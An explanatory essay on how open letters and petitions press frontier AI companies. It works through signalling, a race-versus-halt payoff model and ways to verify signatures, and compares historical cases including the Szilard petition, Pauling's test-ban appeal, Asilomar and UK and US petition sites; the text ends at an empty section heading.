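# Open letters and petitions to AI companies: what they change, and what unverified signatures do to them

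## How an open letter could change a decision

An open letter is a published statement that asks a named person or body to act and is also meant for other readers. It usually ends with a list of signatories. A petition is a request to an authority in which the number of names is a main part of the argument. Both forms are centuries old. Scientists, employees and members of the public now use them to press frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

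The signatories of a staff letter work for the company they write to, or for one of its rivals. For an invited expert statement, organisers privately approach each person they want and publish the names of those who agree to sign. In practice the forms overlap. Organisers may invite a few hundred experts, publish the statement, and then open a web form to everyone.

Letters differ in their signatories, their addressee (the person or body asked to act), their demand, and what follows if the addressee refuses. A dispute at the brain-imaging journal *NeuroImage* shows all four. Its editors wanted the publisher, Elsevier, to lower the $3,450 fee it charged authors. Elsevier refused, and in 2023 all the editors resigned and founded a non-profit rival. Many letters name no consequence. The addressee also doesn't have to be the company whose conduct is at issue. Fortune (2026) reported that more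 than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

### Five routes

A letter can alter a decision in at least five ways.

- The addressee learns something new. In 2011, 83 internet engineers warned the US Congress that two anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, would damage the system that connects web addresses to machines.
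- The signatories threaten a loss. They need leverage for this, meaning something the addressee wants and they can withhold, as *NeuroImage*'s editors could withhold their work.
- Like-minded people find out how many they are. Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist who helped write a 2020 declaration against Covid lockdowns, said in Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* (2020) that it had drawn out scientists who previously felt unable to speak.
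- Reporters and legislators take up the subject. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," one signatory of the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause told Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*.
- Organisers recruit people for later campaigns. American antislavery societies did so with petitions in the 1830s.

The third route depends both on how many employees object and on what they know about one another. A hundred employees may each dislike a contract and each assume that the others are content. An anonymous survey would correct that assumption for anyone who read it, but those readers might not know whether their colleagues had seen it too. A public list creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the number, knows that the others know it, and so on. People who will strike only if enough colleagues join them need that assurance first.

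### Recruitment by petition

In *Recruitment by Petition*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2016) asks why people keep sending petitions to rulers they know will ignore them. He distinguishes a petition's request, traditionally called the prayer, from its list of names, which scholars have mostly neglected. The list gives organisers a database of sympathisers, and collecting it puts canvassers in touch with people they can call on again. It also offers anyone still hesitating what Carpenter calls safety in numbers and notables. On this account, the most important readers of a petition are the people whom canvassers ask to sign it.

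The American antislavery campaign is his main evidence. In 1836 the House of Representatives adopted a "gag rule" that automatically set antislavery petitions aside. The number of petitions still rose, from 159 over the two Congresses before the rule to more than 5,000 in the Congress of 1837–39, which would make little sense if activists cared only about persuading Congress. In Cayuga County, New York, the organisers sent Washington a copy in a single handwriting and kept the original at home, where they could use it. Slavery's defenders held up such copies as proof of fraud, so a list that helped with recruitment could still be poor evidence.

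The petitions also came before the political organisation they seem to have helped build. Carpenter compared counties' votes for the antislavery Liberty Party in 1844 with their petitioning. A statistical model using the petitions of 1837–39 accounted for 33 percent of the variation in the vote, against 24 percent for a model using petitions from around the time of the election. He is cautious about inferring cause, because activists did not pick counties at random and the petitions may only have been the first sign of antislavery feeling that already existed.

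The order of names also matters. In 1561 Protestants in the French town of Nîmes presented a list of grievances that 133 citizens signed at a public meeting and another 188 signed soon afterwards. Men of higher status tended to sign earlier within each group, so the second group opened with prominent names again, as one would expect if organisers were using them to win over later signers. England's rulers considered such recruiting dangerous, and a law of 1661 barred anyone from gathering more than twenty signatures on a petition to change church or state law without prior approval from local authorities.

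Web petitions still give organisers a database of signers, but they don't send a canvasser to the door. Carpenter worries that if every signature brings only further requests for help, people will come to see petitions as another form of advertising. Still, a staff letter can give its organisers a valuable list of colleagues willing to support it publicly, even if the employer rejects the letter.

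### Cheap and costly signatures

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to accept the effort, expense or risk involved. Most online signatures demand far too little of the signer to qualify.

Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would resign over a certain contract. Signing an open letter on a web form takes ten seconds, so 90 of those 100 sign, and so do 540 of the other 900, out of sympathy or because a friend asked. A manager who picks one of the 630 names at random has a 14 percent chance of finding someone who would resign, compared with 10 percent among all employees. Now suppose the letter is a promise to resign by a fixed date. Perhaps 60 of the 100 sign, and only 18 of the other 900. The list shrinks to 78 names, but the chance rises to 77 percent. These figures are invented, but on any list, a signature is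 stronger evidence that someone would resign when people who would resign are much more likely to sign than everyone else.

The price can take several forms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, distinguishes four in a brief on AI:

- tying hands, a public commitment that is embarrassing to abandon;
- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start;
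- instalment costs, which fall due later;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can offset over time.

A public vow to resign ties the signer's hands, while an actual resignation is a sunk cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), an international relations study, reports experiments in which each form could make a signal more believable when the cost was high. Another form, reducible costs, could do so even when the cost was low.

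Opponents of a petition can sometimes make signing it risky. Carpenter cites research finding that Venezuelans who signed a large petition against President Hugo Chávez afterwards saw their earnings and employment fall. When people sign despite that kind of risk, a name alone is strong evidence of conviction. People can also be pressured to sign. Times Higher Education reported that the Stanford medical professor John Ioannidis, in criticising scientific petitions, warned of "covert coercion" of junior academics whose seniors have already signed. A signature is very weak evidence of conviction if the signer had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

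A long list of signatures carries some information even when signing takes little effort. Thousands of names on a paper petition also show that somebody spent months knocking on doors, and a politician can reasonably fear people with that much energy. A web form that spreads by itself is weaker evidence of the organizers' effort.

### Why a company may refuse a halt that its leaders would accept

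A company's leaders may privately agree with a letter's demand and still refuse it because of what their rivals would do, even if the signatures are real and the signers had something to lose by signing. The standard way to show this is a table of payoffs for two companies.

The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares the play of people and language models, supplies a starting point. In each round a company earns 1.0 if both companies develop safely and 2.0 if neither does. If only one cuts corners, it earns 2.4 and its careful rival 0.6. The cost of haste arrives later, as a risk of losing everything. To adapt the game to a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, let "safe" mean halting and "unsafe" mean carrying on, and let a disaster wipe out both companies. Assume, purely for illustration, that the chance of disaster is zero if both halt, 40 percent if one carries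 on and 60 percent if both do. Multiplying each payoff by the chance of escaping disaster gives the following, with company A's result first:

| | B halts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.36, 1.44 |
| **A carries on** | 1.44, 0.36 | 0.80, 0.80 |

Both companies prefer a joint halt (1.00) to a joint race (0.80). But A earns more by carrying on, whether B halts (1.44 against 1.00) or carries on (0.80 against 0.36). The same is true for B, so both race, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A would lose by agreeing to a letter that asked it alone to halt (0.36 against 0.80), but both companies would gain from a letter that secured a joint halt.

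The result depends on the risk. If the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent when one company carries on and 70 percent when both do, a company that races alone expects 0.96, less than the 1.00 it gets from a joint halt, so neither would gain by breaking the halt. Neither would gain by leaving a joint race either, because a company that stopped alone would fall from 0.60 to 0.24. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a public letter from both workforces might help by changing those expectations. If a joint race made disaster 90 percent likely, halting would be better whatever the rival did (0.24 against 0.20 if the rival raced).

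Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same pattern in a much fuller model, in which two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. That is a reason to ask companies to be open about their internal models before asking them to stop.

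*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) identifies other ways to make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a cell of the table. An outside party can raise the value of acting responsibly together (the 1.00), reduce the loss to a company that does so alone (the 0.36), or reduce the gain from taking advantage of that company (the 1.44). Governments can do these things more easily than a single company, which helps explain why some letters about AI companies go to governments.

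Both the head of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have indicated that they might support a pause if other leading AI companies joined. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). The next month, Anthropic rewrote the safety policy in which it had once committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. In a June passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

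Such statements deserve some suspicion. A promise to stop if everyone else stops requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees, so a company that never meant to halt could make it too. A company would give better evidence of its intent by helping with the means of verification, or by giving outside inspectors access before any rival does.

### Checking the names

A self-declared signature is an unchecked name on a form. A verified signature appears only after a stated check, and the checks in use vary considerably in strength.

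| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Somebody typed the name | Whether the person exists, holds the stated job or made the entry |
| Email confirmation | Somebody with access to a mailbox clicked a link | Who that is, and how many mailboxes they have |
| Work email | Somebody with access to an account at the company responded | The person's role, and whether they are staff or a contractor |
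| Direct contact | A known person, reached through an address the organisers found themselves, agreed to sign | Whether outsiders should trust the organisers' word |
| Proof of employment, such as a badge or payslip | The signer held the job on the date shown | Whether the document is genuine, and whether the signer still works there |

Stronger checks on signatures have drawbacks. Employees who think their employer reads their email may not use a work address, so requiring one can exclude the most worried staff. Contacting each signatory directly is practical for hundreds of names but slow for tens of thousands. Asking for proof of employment lets organisers vouch for anonymous signatories, but someone then holds a file that could expose them.

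When checking every signature is too much work, checking a random sample is still useful. If an auditor picks 50 names at random, reaches all 50 people and every one confirms signing, then with 95 percent confidence, less than about 6 percent of the names on the whole list are false.

None of these checks reveals what a signer meant by signing. Struckman and Kupiec contacted early signatories of the pause letter. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, had "disagreed with almost every line", and another had not read the whole text. A list of genuine signatures can therefore still overstate how far the signers agree with the letter's demand.

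### Why academics write them

The most detailed evidence on the people who start such letters comes from studies of climate scientists. Graminius (2020), in *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices*, interviewed 13 people who had initiated or co-written nine letters and found that they worked on them much as they do on research papers. They used forms of peer review, built professional communities and, to some extent, gained professional credit.

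*Open Letters and Climate Communication* (2023) is based on 20 later interviews covering 12 European letters. Frustration and anxiety were among the most common feelings. One researcher could not sleep while "just publishing more studies". Another, who had to speak for an institution at a conference, wanted to leave feeling that the group had tried its hardest, and said "we did it mostly to ourselves". Others regarded a letter as part of a university's ordinary duty to inform the public. The interviewees had started letters and are probably more committed than people who only signed one. Still, the interviews suggest that a letter can satisfy the people who write it even if the addressee never answers, which may be part of why academics keep writing them.

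### Judging whether a letter worked

To judge a letter's effect, we need to know what the signatories asked for, what the addressee then did, and what the addressee would probably have done anyway. The last is the hardest to establish. In 2011, internet engineers asked Congress to stop two bills, and congressional leaders shelved both in January 2012. By then Wikipedia and thousands of other sites had gone dark for a day in protest, so the engineers deserve at most part of the credit. Petitioners can also get too little credit. Judged only by what Congress did at the time, the antislavery petitioners failed, but they also built a movement.

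Evidence of what would have happened without a letter includes the company's earlier plans, other pressures on it in the same weeks, and how similar companies behaved without receiving one. Accounts from people inside the company also help, though executives have reasons to deny giving way and organisers have reasons to claim success. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought AI companies had slowed down because of it, but conceded that "it's impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster".

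## Scientists' appeals on the atomic bomb and on gene splicing

In July 1945 staff of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, petitioned President Harry Truman not to use it on Japan without first offering surrender terms. Officials never sent him the petition. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations the names of 9,235 scientists who wanted an end to nuclear tests, and a partial ban followed in 1963. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, by far the smallest group of the three, asked their colleagues to put off two types of gene-splicing experiment, and their colleagues did.

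### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, helped start the bomb project by drafting the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. By the spring of 1945 he was trying to restrain it. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought a show of American military power would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. In June a committee of Chicago scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb before any attack. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), four senior physicists advising the government rejected the idea, seeing "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

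Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* that by then he no longer expected to stop the bombing. He wanted the scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. The first version of his petition, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs altogether in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, including all the leading physicists, but the chemists held back. They told Szilard that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. Other colleagues said they would sign something milder.

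Szilard rewrote the petition. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), concedes that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". It asks that the United States not use the bomb unless it has published detailed terms and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender. Even then, it asks Truman to decide in the light of his moral responsibilities. With the softer wording, the Chicago list grew only from 59 names to 70.

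The physicist Eugene Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where staff signed their own text calling for a demonstration of the bomb. Decades later Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, checked the sheets in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted 67 names from Oak Ridge, 67 on the Chicago petition and 18 on another version, or about 152 in all. The number could have been higher, but the army stopped the petition's circulation at Oak Ridge, and J. Robert Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers worked. Most of the project's workers couldn't have signed anyway, because they did not know what they were building.

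Nobody had reason to doubt the signatures, since they were handwritten and the army employed or supervised every signer. The difficulty was how to deliver the petition. Several scientists, including James Franck, who had chaired the Chicago committee, would sign only if it went through official channels. Szilard feared that officials would file it away until the war was over, but he gave in and later regretted it.

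- On 19 July Szilard handed it to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago project.
- On 24 July Compton wrote to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, urging speed and enclosing a poll of 150 scientists.
- On 25 July Nichols sent the papers to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. He recommended forwarding them to the president "with the proper comments".
- On 1 August, a week later, Groves's office delivered them to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson's assistant put them in a secret file.
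- On 6 August the United States bombed Hiroshima. Truman was on a ship in the Atlantic, on the way home from the Potsdam conference.

Nichols also told Groves that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans. In the poll, 15 percent of the scientists wanted whatever military use would end the war fastest, and 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols later added these together and wrote that 61 percent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* included the same 46 percent when it reported that 72 percent wanted some kind of demonstration before full use.

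In May 1946 R. Gordon Arneson, the secretary of the committee that had advised on the bomb, recorded why the petition had gone no further: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to give their views through their advisory panel, and the president was abroad. Gest found no comment on the petition by Truman or Stimson, but Truman may have heard of it afterwards. When Szilard told the White House in August that he meant to publish it, he learned by telegram that the matter had gone to the president for a decision.

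The petition probably wouldn't have changed anything even if Truman had read it in time. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy, disagreed with the plan to bomb without warning. He met with Truman and argued that the navy's blockade had made a full invasion unnecessary, but the plans didn't change. Truman later told the White House aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks the project had too much momentum by then for anyone to reverse it, and Gest, who had signed the petition, agrees.

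The signers also had no leverage. They didn't threaten to stop work, and by mid-July the bomb was ready for testing. Because the project was secret, they couldn't appeal to the public or the press. After the war Groves had the petition classified again, and it stayed secret until the late 1950s, so even Szilard's modest aim of going on record took more than a decade.

Signing carried risks, though. Groves was already looking for evidence against Szilard on 4 July 1945, when he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser about him (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Gene Dannen, who published an edition of Szilard's petition, found two later lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates many of them left the project. Dannen concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. The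 National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers went on working in the weapons industry, though some left because of their own moral objections.

### Pauling's list and the Senate

Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954, could campaign publicly. He said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that the petition began with a speech he gave in St. Louis on the harm done by radioactive fallout. The next day he and two other professors, Barry Commoner and Ted Condon, each drafted a text, and they chose mainly Pauling's. They posted it to about 25 scientists they knew, all of whom signed. Pauling's wife, students and laboratory staff then sent out hundreds of copies listing these early signers. The organisers in Nîmes seem to have done something similar by putting prominent signers first.

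According to the National Library of Medicine, more than 2,000 American scientists agreed to Pauling's appeal within ten days, and he released it on 3 June 1957. President Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence". Pauling widened the appeal to other countries, and the list sent to the United Nations in January 1958 included 37 Nobel laureates. Signatures kept arriving, and Time later gave a total of 11,021 from 49 countries, while Pauling remembered about 13,000.

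Two years later, the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, under its acting chairman Thomas Dodd, attacked the list. Pauling had given the United Nations typed lists of names. In *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, Dodd (1960) wrote that any official who received such a petition would ignore it or ask for the original signatures. He added that the normal way to authenticate a petition's names is to have whoever collected them certify them. The subcommittee therefore wanted both the signatures and the letters helpers had sent with them.

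Pauling refused to name the people who had helped him gather signatures. The Press' *Anti-Test Campaign* (1960) reported from Washington that in June he told the senators they would use the names for reprisals. He said he would not protect himself "by sacrificing the idealistic young people" who had helped. By refusing, he risked a charge of contempt of Congress and, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Linus Carl Pauling* (1960), a jail sentence. He kept records, though, and in a letter of July 12, 1960, now in his archive, he updated his lawyer, A. L. Wirin, on his progress in compiling a list of the signers. His papers also contain a handwritten list of people who had sent in copies of the petition.

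Dodd had a point about the typing, since readers had to take Pauling's word for the names. But he did not identify one false name, and he accepted that the great majority had signed in good faith. He said the subcommittee was investigating "one thing and one thing only": whether Communists had taken a substantial part in organising the petition and whether it had served Soviet propaganda. The helpers' letters mattered more to that inquiry than to checking the names. If the senators had only wanted to test the list, they could have written to a random sample of the scientists on it without learning who had collected the signatures.

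In March 1961 the subcommittee accused Pauling of "consistent pro-Soviet bias", a charge reported in New Zealand by The Press in *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). Opponents can attack a petition if its organiser cannot show where the names came from, even when the names are genuine. In Pauling's case, the records that would have verified the list would also have exposed the people who compiled it.

### How much credit for the test ban?

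The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which was less than the petition had demanded. *Linus Pauling* (Abrams, 2000) quotes Gunnar Jahn, who chaired the Norwegian Nobel Committee, asking at the Peace Prize ceremony that December whether anyone believed the treaty would have come when it did without a scientist like Pauling. Pauling also thought the petition had influenced President Kennedy. Both men had an obvious interest in believing that Pauling had made a difference, since Jahn was presenting the prize and Pauling was receiving it.

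Historians spread the credit more widely. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, credits Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who pressed for the treaty, and argues that Norman Cousins, a private citizen, also played a critical role. Wittner adds that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the search for a ban new impetus. That was almost five years after Pauling went to the United Nations. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) write that thousands of scientists led by Pauling gave technical support to something the public already wanted, and that this "helped enable" the treaty. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist von Hippel (2025) concludes from this and later treaties that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

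New Politics' *An Intellectual Activist* describes an interview Wittner found in which Adrian Fisher, a senior arms control official under Kennedy, recalled that public pressure, including pickets outside the White House, had delayed the resumption of American tests. Fisher was talking about the wider movement, not Pauling's list. The petition probably helped by making opposition to fallout scientifically respectable, but nobody has shown that the treaty would have failed without it.

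### From the Gordon Conference to the NIH guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The scientists making it were the first to worry about it. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to join DNA from SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes, to other DNA. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, warned that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that the experiment was safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

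By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it still worked. Scientists at that year's Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of such work, and Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll published a letter about them in *Science*. The academy's president asked Paul Berg for help, and Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974.

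In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first was making new self-copying bacterial DNA that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to self-copying DNA. They asked colleagues to weigh work with other animal DNA carefully, but did not ask them to stop it. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee on hazards and guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

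Many scientists protested the gene-splicing moratorium, yet the National Library of Medicine describes it as "universally observed". The letter did not provide for inspections, so this judgement depends on nobody having found a breach.

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Over four days the participants agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. An NIH committee turned their advice into guidelines, which the agency issued in July 1976. These matched each type of experiment with a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment:

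| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, unlikely to colonise the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
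| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

The NIH could amend the guidelines as evidence came in. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected.

### Why the halt held, and whether AI is similar

The organisers of the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development cited Asilomar as a precedent. Four features of the 1974 case help to explain why scientists observed the halt, and AI differs on most of them.

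Eleven people, including leaders of the field, signed the 1974 letter on gene splicing. It cites experiments by four of them, Cohen, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, as examples of what had become possible. The signers were giving up the same work they asked others to give up, which made their signatures more credible, and each could keep the promise by not doing an experiment. Most people who sign AI letters are academics or employees, who can't stop a company's training run alone. Only the heads of the companies can do that, and there are few frontier AI companies, so a short letter from their heads is conceivable and could be the closest AI comes to the 1974 letter. So far, though, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic have only indicated that they might stop if the others did.

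The 1974 list was also narrow. Biologists could obey it and still have plenty of other work to do, and they could usually tell whether it covered a planned experiment. They could also expect the wait to end, since Berg and colleagues had asked for a meeting early the next year, which took place seven months after the letter. AI companies train general models, and the same training run can produce both useful and dangerous abilities, some of which the developer discovers only afterwards. A limit on computing power would be clear, but it would stop most of what a frontier company exists to do. A ban on one practice, such as letting a model run its own training without human review, would be closer to Berg's list.

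The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who broke the rules. This helps explain compliance after 1976 more than it explains the halt, because in 1974 the NIH had no guidelines to enforce. Still, most of the American researchers knew that the letter's request had gone to the agency that paid them. Frontier AI companies depend on investors and customers, and no public body has a comparable hold over their budgets. A government that wanted the same control would need to use law or its power over the supply of chips.

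There was little commercial money in gene splicing in 1974. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, in 1976. Before that, the main reward for being first was scientific credit, which a biologist who broke the halt could get only by publishing and so revealing the breach. An AI company can profit from a model without describing how it was made, and can use a secret model to speed up its own research. AI companies therefore have more incentive to break a halt, and their rivals are less likely to notice.

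We can't tell from one successful halt which of these features it needed. Perhaps it succeeded because seven months was short enough that few people minded. But AI matches Asilomar less well on the list, the funder and the money, and only possibly matches it on the signatories, so Asilomar gives little reason to expect that AI companies would stop in response to a letter.

### What Asilomar left out

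Critics, including Senator Edward Kennedy in 1975, have objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. The letter had called for a meeting of "involved scientists", people whose careers depended on the research going ahead. At Asilomar, journalists were there to report, while lawyers helped with legal and ethical issues. But the meeting dealt mainly with how to keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratory. It left aside whether anyone should alter human genes, who would own the results and what armies might do with them.

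In the scientists' defence, their narrow agenda was a large part of why they could agree within four days. A meeting on the ethics of altering human beings might have ended without any rules. The National Library of Medicine also credits the scientists' caution with calming public fears. Some members of the public still wanted a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents studied the matter. The board recommended letting the research go ahead, with more safeguards than the NIH required.

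## Official petition sites and public comment systems

Leo Szilard's petition never reached President Truman because officials kept it from him. Official petition sites remove that obstacle because a government or parliament collects the signatures itself and promises to respond once there are enough of them. Public comment systems do something similar for regulation. When an American federal agency wants to change a rule, it usually has to invite comments from anyone and consider them before it decides.

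### Petition sites in London and Washington

The Scottish Parliament offered the first e-petition platform in 1999, according to *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019*. Tony Blair's government opened one for Downing Street in 2006, and the coalition government replaced it in 2011. The current site, which the government and Parliament share, dates from July 2015. The University of Leeds' *Westminster marks 10 years of e-petitions with keynote by Professor Leston-Bandeira* (2025) reports that more than 30 million people had signed a petition on the site by its tenth anniversary.

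Under the rules in UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, only British citizens and UK residents may start or sign a petition. The creator finds five supporters, and staff check the text and publish it if it meets the standards. Each signer confirms by clicking a link in an email. At 10,000 signatures, the government replies in writing. At 100,000, the Petitions Committee, a group of up to eleven backbench MPs, considers the petition for a debate and almost always schedules one.

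Staff at the official petition site reject petitions about something an independent organisation has done. Someone who wants an AI company to stop training a model therefore can't use the site to ask the company, but could use it to ask the government to regulate the company. The government has no duty to answer petitions on other websites, where most campaigns against companies collect signatures.

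The White House ran a petition site, We the People, from September 2011 to January 2021. Signers gave a name and an email address and clicked a confirmation link. At first the Obama administration promised to answer any petition with 5,000 signatures. It raised the threshold to 25,000 within weeks and to 100,000 in January 2013, and petitions had 30 days to reach it. By October 2016 it had answered 321 of the 323 petitions that qualified, after an average wait of 117 days. The site stayed up under President Trump, but his administration answered no petitions until March 2018. By then, a petition for the release of Trump's tax returns had passed a million signatures. On the day Joe Biden took office, the site's address began to redirect to the White House home page.

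A promise to reply is worth more if somebody other than the addressee can enforce it. In Britain, the House of Commons Petitions Committee has that role, but no comparable body can make an AI company answer a letter. Helen Jones, the committee's first chair, recalled on the Hansard Society podcast *Do petitions work?* (2025) that the government had objected to the committee's first inquiry. She replied, "I do not serve the Government, I serve the House", and the inquiry went ahead.

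### How many petitions get an answer

Most petitions fall far short of the threshold. Researchers have counted them on each of the British sites. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (2013) covers the oldest site, *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2013) covers its successor, and Vidgen and Yasseri's *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) covers the first parliament to use the present system.

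| Site | Petitions studied | Share that earned a reply | Share that reached 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing Street site, opened in 2006 | over 8,000 | 6% (at 500 signatures) | no such threshold |
| Government site, August 2011 to February 2013 | 19,789 | 0.7% (at 10,000) | 0.1% |
| Present site, 2015–17 | 10,950 | 4.4% (at 10,000) | 0.6% |

The last row makes petitions look more successful than they were. Staff rejected about two-thirds of the 31,173 petitions submitted in 2015–17. Counting those rejections, only 1.6 percent of submissions received a reply. Among the published petitions, 64 percent attracted fewer than a hundred signatures, while the top ten collected 30 percent of all signatures.

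Early speed matters a great deal to a petition's success. On the 2011 site, petitions that reached 100,000 signatures within three months had gathered an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. The subject seems to matter much less. Vidgen and Yasseri sorted the petitions into ten issues and found that the chance of reaching 10,000 signatures varied only from about 3 to 6 percent. Few petitions kept growing once they had passed a threshold, perhaps because their creators stopped campaigning or because people thought no more signatures were needed. A final total of 105,000 may therefore show only that somebody organised quickly and stopped after passing 100,000, so it is a poor guide to how many people agree with the petition.

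### How many change a policy

The British site publishes counts of replies and debates, but not of policies changed. In April 2026, UK Parliament's *Petitions* page listed 282 petitions with a government response, 52 that MPs had debated, 16 waiting for a debate, and only one listed as not debated. In typical replies shown that week, ministers said they had no plans for an abortion bill and defended the Chagos Islands deal that petitioners wanted stopped.

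For *Parliamentary petitions and public engagement* (2019), Leston-Bandeira spent six months with the Petitions Committee, observed 55 sessions and interviewed 17 MPs, petitioners and staff. Very few petitions led to action. The system's main effect was to involve the public with Parliament, which is a benefit but usually not what the petitioners had asked for.

Some petitions have succeeded. The BBC's *Clarkson for PM, attacks on police dogs* describes Finn's Law, named after a police dog who nearly died of stab wounds. A petition for tougher penalties gained 130,000 signatures in 11 days, and an act protecting service animals came into force within three years. The committee's first inquiry, which the government had objected to, followed a petition for research into brain tumours, and Jones says it won a £40 million pledge from a minister. In the United States, a 2013 petition to let people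 unlock their mobile phones got a favourable reply from the White House two weeks after it qualified, and Congress passed a law the following year.

These requests were narrow and cheap for the government to grant, and no large party had staked its reputation on refusing them. Charities were also campaigning in the brain tumour case, so the result can't be credited to the petition alone. The largest British petitions asked for much more. The government refused both a 2019 petition to cancel Brexit, which nearly 6.1 million people signed, and another to stop a state visit by Donald Trump, which 1.9 million signed.

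Catherine McKinnell, who chaired the committee before becoming a minister, told the Hansard Society how petitions can have a slower effect. As chair, she took up petitions from parents whose children had died by suicide or drowned, and as a minister she later worked on a school curriculum that included suicide prevention and water safety. Someone who checked only the government's first reply would have recorded those petitions as failures.

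Other petitioners didn't need the government to agree. In 2017, 368,423 people signed a We the People petition asking that the Pentagon classify Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, as a terrorist organisation. Its creator told Politico that the whole point was to get conservatives to share and discuss it. Antislavery organisers in the 1830s similarly kept canvassing after Congress had stopped listening.

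### Contact from a legislator's own voters

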